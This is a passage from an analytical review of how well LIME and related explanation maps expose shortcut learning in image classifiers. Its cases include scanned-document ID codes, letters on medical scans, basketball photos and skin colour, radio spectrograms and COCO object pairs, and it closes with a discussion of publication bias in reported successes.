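On 3dshapes (second row), a heatmap was almost always enough for the detector to identify a classifier that relied on a signal, even when the image lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see nothing obvious in these heatmaps.

The score has a basis in information theory. If half the explanations come from each kind of classifier, the lowest average loss that any detector can reach, in bits, is

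$$\ell_{\min}=1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{spurious}},P_{\text{normal}})$$

where $P_{\text{spurious}}$ and $P_{\text{normal}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of classifier. $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the detectors were too far from this ideal for the loss to be a good estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead. A high accuracy proves that the explanations differ. A low one doesn't prove that they are the same, since a better detector might succeed.

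It is less clear that the shortcut was unknown in any useful sense, because the detector had learned from thousands of explanations labelled "spurious" or "normal", all from classifiers with the same signal it was tested on. Someone who trains 70 classifiers to rely on a stripe must already suspect the stripe, and could test for it by pasting it onto some pictures. A more relevant test would train the detector on squares and try it on stripes. If it still worked, the explanations would contain some general mark of a shortcut, which would be a very useful discovery.

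The detector may also have picked up something other than the shortcut. The spurious classifiers had an easy signal for one class, so training put less pressure on them to learn that class's shape properly. This could change their heatmaps even on images without the shortcut, which would be consistent with the near-perfect scores on unrelated clean pictures. Such a side effect might be just as useful for finding shortcuts, if it also appears in large networks trained on photographs.

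### Visible, present and known

The papers by Adebayo and colleagues and by Cardozo and colleagues have almost opposite titles, but their results are compatible. One found that people and simple comparisons get little from explanations of an unfamiliar shortcut. The other found that a detector trained on that same shortcut gets a lot. Most of the disagreement across this literature disappears once each experiment is sorted by whether the signal was visible, whether it was in the pictures under inspection, and whether the inspector knew about it:

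| Experiment | Visible? | In the pictures? | Known to the inspector? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky and wolf | yes | in about half | no | 25 of 27 students named snow |
| Sky and bamboo, maps | yes | yes | yes, through the ideal maps | most methods highlighted the background |
| Tag, maps of tagged pictures | yes | yes | yes, through the ideal maps | highlighted, but with many false alarms |
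| Tag, maps of clean pictures | yes | no | no | no clear warning |
| Blur, maps of blurred pictures | barely | yes | yes, through the ideal maps | mostly missed |
| Detector | mostly | in some | yes, through its training | 57% to 100% accurate |

The MIT experiment fits this pattern less well. The inspectors knew the signal and it was in the pictures, yet most methods did little better than chance, perhaps partly because some of the signals, such as changes in brightness, were subtle. Adebayo and colleagues summarise the same work as showing that the methods are ineffective for signals that aren't visible. But the experiment suggests that the methods can fail even when the signal is known, visible and in the right picture.

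The husky study is the only one in which uninformed people clearly identified a shortcut, and the only one that showed them LIME. The result can't be credited to LIME alone, though, because the tasks differed. The students had to name a feature, while Adebayo's participants had to decide whether to recommend a product, and someone could notice a strange background and still give a rating of 3. The annotators who spotted the chain-link fence for Wong and colleagues also did so without being told, and they had no maps. When a signal is large and familiar, a well-chosen set of photographs may explain much of people's success in spotting it.

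Choosing the photographs is therefore at least as important as choosing the method. If a signal appears in a share $q$ of the pictures, the chance that at least one of $n$ random pictures contains it is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If 1% of X-rays carry a tag, a random sample of ten has about a 10% chance of including at least one tagged X-ray, and it takes a sample of about 300 to raise that chance to 95%. Sampling within each predicted class improves the odds, because a signal that drives predictions towards one class will be more common among the images the classifier assigns to that class.

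Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to pick examples automatically. Their method gives each feature $j$ an importance $I_j$, based on how strongly it figures in the explanations of many examples, then chooses a small set $V$ that covers as much importance as possible:

$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{some } i\in V \text{ has } W_{ij}>0\bigr]\,I_j$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s weight in the explanation of example $i$. An example that repeats features already covered adds nothing. In their experiments on text, this helped people choose the better of two classifiers more often than random examples did.

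"Why Should I Trust You?" leaves applying submodular pick to images for later work, because each photograph has its own superpixels. Deep features avoid this problem because the network computes the same ones for every photograph. An analyst could use each feature's contribution to the predicted class as $W_{ij}$, let submodular pick choose the photographs, and then run LIME on the features that matter in each. The method would then be more likely to choose a photograph with the tag, provided the network has a feature that responds to the tag.

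## Shortcuts found in trained classifiers

Outside such experiments, researchers don't know in advance whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, and they have no ideal map to compare LIME's output with. A highlighted region then only suggests a possible shortcut. Its value depends on whether the researchers already suspected that region and whether they tested it afterwards. In most published cases, they had noticed something odd in the data before they ran LIME.

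### Basketball players and skin colour

One of the earliest cases came from a careful choice of pictures. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, attacked a ResNet-101 with small pixel changes meant to make it misclassify ImageNet pictures. Pictures that it still classified correctly after ten steps of the attack became the prototypes of their class. Pictures that it got wrong after one step became the "criticisms", examples that represent the class badly. For "basketball", they inspected a subset of each:

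| Pictures | At least one black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

The basketball training pictures are almost balanced by race, so counting people within the class would not have revealed a problem. Stock and Cisse suggest that black people may still be more common in basketball pictures than in other ImageNet classes, which could be enough to create a shortcut.

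Stock and Cisse then collected pairs of similar pictures from the internet that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people. The network labelled every picture showing a black person as "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels. This is fairly good evidence that skin colour affected the labels, but pictures from the web always differ in other ways, and Stock and Cisse show examples instead of a rate over many pairs. Editing the skin colour within one picture would have been a cleaner test.

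Stock and Cisse used LIME last, on a single test picture. They revealed the superpixels in order of importance and write that the most important ones show the jersey and the player's skin colour, but their caption lists the writing on the jersey first and then the ball. Even a clear map couldn't have shown whether the classifier relied on skin colour, because a superpixel on an arm contains the arm's shape and pose as well as its colour.

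Another of Stock and Cisse's experiments shows a risk in LIME's usual display. Annotators saw pictures that the attack had altered, together with the network's prediction. They agreed with 22% of the predictions when they saw whole pictures, and with 31% when they saw only LIME's top eight superpixels. Sometimes the superpixels drew attention to an object that was really present, such as a tripod. In other cases the display hid the context that made the label look wrong. Stock and Cisse count the higher agreement as a benefit of explanations, but the display could mislead someone looking for shortcuts.

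### Identification codes on scanned documents

RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 greyscale scans of documents in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and budgets. Many of the scans carry printed identification codes that are specific to their category. Telnoff and colleagues describe two earlier studies of these codes. In 2024, Saifullah and colleagues found that networks' reliance on the codes affected 25% to 50% of predictions, and that standard LIME failed to reveal this reliance. When Larson and colleagues obscured the codes in 2025, the accuracy of leading models fell substantially.

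Researchers had suspected the shortcut and confirmed it with a test before the new maps were made. This makes RVL-CDIP unusually useful, because researchers can check LIME against a known shortcut that nobody planted.

Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the full training set and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. They filled hidden segments with black, showed each segment with probability one half, and fitted a linear surrogate without a penalty. What they varied was the segmentation. Besides Quickshift and SLIC, they tried text boxes, the rectangles that text-recognition software draws around printed text, as well as regular grids and combinations of the two:

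| Segments | Stability (Spearman) | R squared | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 10 by 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
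| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes did better than both superpixel algorithms on every measure. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to the boxes matching the structure of the document. The number of segments seems to matter more for stability, since the most stable maps came from a plain grid of 16 rectangles that ignores where the text is. Adding one segment for the rest of the page made the insertion and deletion scores much worse, although the text boxes were the same, so these scores depend heavily on whether LIME can hide the background.

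Quickshift has a higher R squared than SLIC, but its maps are much less stable. One possible reason is that more segments give the surrogate more freedom to fit noise. The last two rows are consistent with this, because the finer grid has a higher R squared but lower stability.

The researchers then checked where the identification code ranked in 60 documents. With text boxes, it was the most important segment in 15. With SLIC, it reached the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so LIME's usual display of five superpixels would have left it out.

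Like a planted hospital tag, a code is so small that SLIC tends to merge it with its surroundings or split it, which can dilute the weight LIME gives it. In one of the paper's examples, a split code still received noticeable weight, apparently because the classifier depended on it so strongly.

The comparison somewhat favours text boxes because it starts from the documents in which they ranked the code first. There may be other documents in which only SLIC ranked it first. Telnoff and colleagues also don't report how many of the 60 documents carried a code, so the remaining 45 could include misses, documents without codes and documents whose codes the classifier ignored. The sample was small because checking each map took a lot of computing and manual work.

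They also don't report what happened to the predictions when they covered the code in those 15 documents. The deletion test is similar, since it hides the top-ranked segment first, but the table gives only averages over all the documents. Larson and colleagues' results make it very plausible that the predictions depend on the code, though those results come from other networks.

Using text boxes also assumes that the evidence is in the text. The boxes work well for a printed code, but an analyst who uses only text boxes would miss a shortcut in a staple mark, a dark scanning border or the colour of the paper.

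### Letters and borders in medical scans

Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2021) also started from letters on the scans in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in COVID CT-Scan Classifiers*. Their 746 CT images came from published papers, and they noticed that letters and coloured marks seemed to be unevenly distributed between the COVID and non-COVID images. They trained several networks and compared seven explanation methods, including LIME with about 15 SLIC superpixels.

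One COVID image had a red letter "D" in the top left corner. LIME and four of the other methods highlighted the region around the letter for a VGG16 network. On an image without coloured marks, the network's maps highlighted the bottom edge, where the support under the patient was visible. Agreement between methods that work differently makes a fault in LIME less likely. But Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues do not report covering the letter or the support to check whether the prediction changed.

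They also compared two versions of a DenseNet, another kind of network, saved at different points in training. The maps for one version, with a validation accuracy of 89.8%, highlighted the "D". The maps for the other, with 90.7%, highlighted the lungs. They conclude that a slight improvement in accuracy can accompany a drastic change in what a network has learned. But the improvement amounts to one of the 118 validation images, and both versions had the same test accuracy, 80.3%, so a better conclusion is that accuracy couldn't distinguish them. The weights around the "D" were very low, so the first version may have relied on the letter only slightly.

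*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, also from 2021, went further by removing the suspected region. Its 2,678 chest X-rays came from eight sources, and many had printed notes about the machine, hospital or patient. The researchers ran LIME on every test image and added up the most important regions for each network and class. This is more informative than showing a few chosen examples. The highlighted regions were often outside the lungs.

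The researchers then blacked out everything except the lungs and trained new networks. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct, fell for COVID-19 and for other lung opacities but not for healthy lungs. This suggests that the area outside the lungs helps predict the labels in this collection. The drop doesn't measure how much the original networks used that area, because the researchers didn't test those networks on the altered images. Imperfect lung outlines could also explain some of the drop.

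The new LIME maps mostly showed the shape of the lungs, which was almost inevitable because hiding a region that is already black changes nothing. More importantly, a network could still identify an X-ray's source fairly well from the lungs alone. Most COVID-19 images came from one source and most healthy ones from another, so a classifier could still use the source as a shortcut. Sources may differ in contrast or sharpness across the whole image, so a LIME map could highlight only the lungs while the classifier was using the source. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the network may have identified the source partly by recognising the disease.

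Poudel and Veksler (2026) offer weaker evidence in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*. They trained three networks to detect lung cancer in CT scans, with accuracies of 93.75% to 98.61%. In every misclassified scan, LIME mostly highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as the chest wall or the background. Poudel and Veksler connect this to shortcut learning but report no test in which they hid those areas. The test set contained about 120 of the 1,190 scans, so the three networks together made only around a dozen errors. For correct predictions, LIME mostly highlighted areas inside the lungs, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests.

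Poudel and Veksler also found that the networks' predictions correlated at about 0.99, while their LIME maps correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. They conclude that the networks reach the same answers by fundamentally different reasoning. This may be true, but it is unclear how much of the disagreement between maps is noise from LIME's random masks, because they don't report how well repeated runs on the same network correlate for the CT scans. On the RVL-CDIP documents, that correlation was only 0.43 with Quickshift, which Poudel and Veksler also used.

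Stronger tests of text markers exist, but they didn't use LIME. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, examined classifiers that recognise whether an X-ray shows a frontal view. A classifier trained on the original X-rays became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the printed text. Classifiers trained without text did well whichever way the researchers removed it. This makes the first result much stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the text, because it suggests that removing the text didn't simply damage the images.

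*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) found another dependence on text inside a chest X-ray network. An attention head mixes information between patches of the image, using weights that determine how much each patch contributes. In 123 of 200 X-rays, one head concentrated on the corners. In one example, a single patch with printed text received a weight of 0.346, about 68 times what it would have received if all patches had counted equally. High contrast within the corner predicted this behaviour, but brightness didn't. The weights show where this head gets its information but, as with a concept map, not whether the diagnosis depends on it.

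### Background in radio emissions

Image classifiers can also classify spectrograms, images that plot the strength of each frequency in a signal over time. Grimes, Church and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME*, trained a ResNet-18 to identify 18 electronic devices from the electrical noise each adds to a building's wiring. Its accuracy was close to 100%. They wanted to know which frequencies it used and whether it would still work against a different background.

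They ran LIME on 400 spectrograms of a Wii U games console and counted how often each pixel fell within the three most important superpixels. Adding up the results across spectrograms makes sense because a given frequency is always in the same row, whereas a patch of snow can be anywhere in a photograph. The count was high in the gap between two of the console's frequency bands, which are at about 25 and 100 kHz.

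Grimes and colleagues explain this as a side effect of Quickshift. Superpixels tend to end where brightness changes sharply, so a segment that fills the gap also touches the bands on either side. They therefore plotted the change in the total from one row to the next, and the peaks matched frequencies in the console's recordings.

LIME didn't reveal any dependence on the background here, but the match doesn't rule it out, because the recordings contain electrical noise from the building as well as from the console. Grimes and colleagues also chose this way of plotting the results after seeing the first map. Hiding only the gap would have been a simple way to test their explanation.

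New recordings provided much better evidence. In *Adversarial Training for EM Classification Networks* (2020), the same group trained networks to tell whether a vacuum pump was on or off, with the recorder at three distances from the pump. These are the accuracies of an ordinary network:

| Location of the pump | Training data | Later parts of the same recordings | New recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
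| On the same electrical panel | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Elsewhere in the building | 100% | 87.2% | 76.2% |
| In a nearby building | 92.2% | 69.6% | 61.3% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen with distance simply because the signal was weaker. But distance can't explain the drop from later parts of the same recordings to new ones, which was 11 percentage points within the building and 8 for the nearby building. The distance was the same and the background had changed, so the network probably relied partly on the background. Some of this drop may arise because the researchers picked the stage of training that did best on the later parts.

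They also trained a second classifier to identify the recording conditions from the network's deep features, and it was very accurate. The features therefore contained information about the background, though this doesn't show that the network used it in its decisions. When they trained the network to remove this information from its features and added random noise to the training images, accuracy on new recordings within the building rose to 83.0%. Without the noise, accuracy was 74.4%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.2%, so removing background information alone doesn't explain the improvement.

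They then used LIME to check that the improved networks relied on the pump's frequencies, and took the results as reassuring. They show no LIME plots of the ordinary network for the two more distant locations, so it's unknown whether LIME would have exposed its problem there. An unidentified device near the recorder was also emitting at about 60 kHz, close to the pump's strongest frequency, so a map that highlights 60 kHz can't show which of the two devices a network is responding to.

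### Removing and adding the suspected object

A convincing test changes the suspected object, leaves the rest of the picture alone and measures how often the prediction changes. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, do this for pairs of objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines around the objects. For a main object $M$ and a possibly spurious object $S$, they estimate

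$$r_{M,S}=\Pr\bigl[\hat y_M(x_{-S})\neq\hat y_M(x)\;\big|\;x\text{ contains both }M\text{ and }S\bigr]$$

where $\hat y_M$ is the classifier's decision on whether $M$ is present, and $x_{-S}$ is the picture with $S$ covered by grey. For tennis rackets and people, the result was 63%. In almost two thirds of the pictures with both, covering the people changed the decision about the racket, even though the racket was still there.

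This number alone doesn't prove that the classifier relies on people. A large grey patch can disturb a classifier whatever it covers, as the grey-filled photographs labelled "jigsaw puzzle" showed. Covering an equally large area of background would be a useful control.

Plumb and colleagues ran a different check, using only unaltered photographs. The classifier detected 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people but 41.2% in pictures without them. They added photographs from Google Images where needed so that each group had at least 30. Even with 30 pictures, the standard error of the lower figure would be about 9 percentage points, far less than the 45-point gap.

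Unaltered photographs have their own weakness, because a racket without a player may also be smaller or partly hidden in a bag. The covering test avoids this problem by comparing each picture with itself, so the two results together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

Another test is whether the classifier falsely reports rackets more often when people are in the picture. All of its false detections occurred in pictures with people, but the false-detection rate was only 0.5 percentage points higher than in pictures without people. So a person seems to help the classifier confirm a racket but is rarely enough to make it report one that isn't there. The experiments that pasted chain-link fences and water into photographs also tested the effect of adding something to a picture.

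Plumb and colleagues also show that a map can mislead. When they removed the player from one photograph, the classifier missed the racket, and when they removed the racket instead, it still reported one. But a gradient map of the photograph suggested that the classifier wasn't relying on the player.

In 29 of about 2,700 pairs of objects, covering the second object changed at least 40% of the classifier's decisions. Some of these shortcuts would be hard to guess from the data. For example, people were no more common in pictures with toothbrushes than in other pictures, but the classifier still relied on them to detect toothbrushes. A separate experiment varied the correlation between objects in 13 pairs. For 5 of these, even a very strong correlation hardly affected accuracy on balanced data, so it had apparently not become a shortcut.

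Another of the 29 pairs was ties and cats, which rarely appear together. The classifier had apparently learned to treat a cat as evidence against a tie. LIME could give the cat a negative weight when explaining the tie prediction, but its usual display would leave the cat out.

The method needs outlines of every object it tests. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning*, point out that drawing these outlines is slow and expensive. They instead swap small square patches between pictures of two classes and look for large drops in the classifier's certainty. On small pictures of clothing, the certainty fell sharply when they swapped the patch at the position of a planted square. The drop was smaller for some pairs of pictures because the replacement patch was also bright. Swapping patches avoids covering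 parts of the picture with grey boxes, but the result still depends on what replaces the hidden part.

Plumb and colleagues tried two other methods that don't need outlines. For skin lesions, they used a simple grouping of superpixels to locate the coloured stickers that a classifier had used as a shortcut. For tennis rackets, they "added" or "removed" a person by shifting the network's activations along a direction much like a CAV for people. They used both methods to create training data for correcting the classifier, but an analyst could also use such edits to test a suspicion raised by a LIME map.

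If the map shows a deep feature, the analyst has to test both the link from the object to the feature and the link from the feature to the label.

### Why published cases overstate LIME's success

Researchers can publish a shortcut that LIME finds, but they usually don't know when it misses one, and may present its map as evidence that the classifier is sound. Suppose 100 groups each use LIME to explain a classifier, 40 of the classifiers rely on shortcuts, and LIME reveals ten of these. If every group published its results, the literature would contain ten discoveries and 90 reassuring maps, 30 of them for classifiers that rely on shortcuts. A reader who collected only the discoveries would not see that LIME had missed three quarters of the shortcuts.

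Researchers could recognise LIME's misses on RVL-CDIP because they had established the dependence on codes by other means. Most studies have no such check. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation*, from September 2026, presents LIME maps of several skin conditions. It concludes that the maps highlight the lesions and not the background, and confirm that the model "focuses on the right features for diagnosis".

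In *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of skin images but showed the first case from each class instead of choosing examples. In two of their four LIME examples, the supporting regions were in the skin around the lesion. This suggests how much the choice of pictures can affect the impression a paper gives, though four examples are very few and don't prove that there was a shortcut.

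One study compared outlined lesions with maps from Grad-CAM and two related methods, and with a fixed disc in the middle of every picture. The disc had an average overlap of 0.47 with the lesions, while the three methods scored 0.25 to 0.35. Lesions in these pictures are usually near the centre, so even a map that ignores the picture can appear to locate them. The study didn't test LIME, but a central LIME region is weak evidence for the same reason.

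Reporting how many maps the researchers examined would help readers judge how common a shortcut is. In *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of correct predictions and in 9 of them saw signs that the network was responding to artefacts. A reader who saw only a few selected maps could have concluded that this never happened or that it happened all the time. The count is based on how the maps looked to clinicians, so it doesn't show how many predictions would have changed without the artefacts.

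To measure LIME's success rate, researchers would have to find shortcuts by another method first and then count how many of them LIME reveals. The 29 pairs from COCO would suit this well. People who didn't know which object was suspected could look at the LIME maps and write down what they thought the classifier was using. Adding pairs for which covering the second object changed almost no decisions would show how often the maps lead to false alarms.
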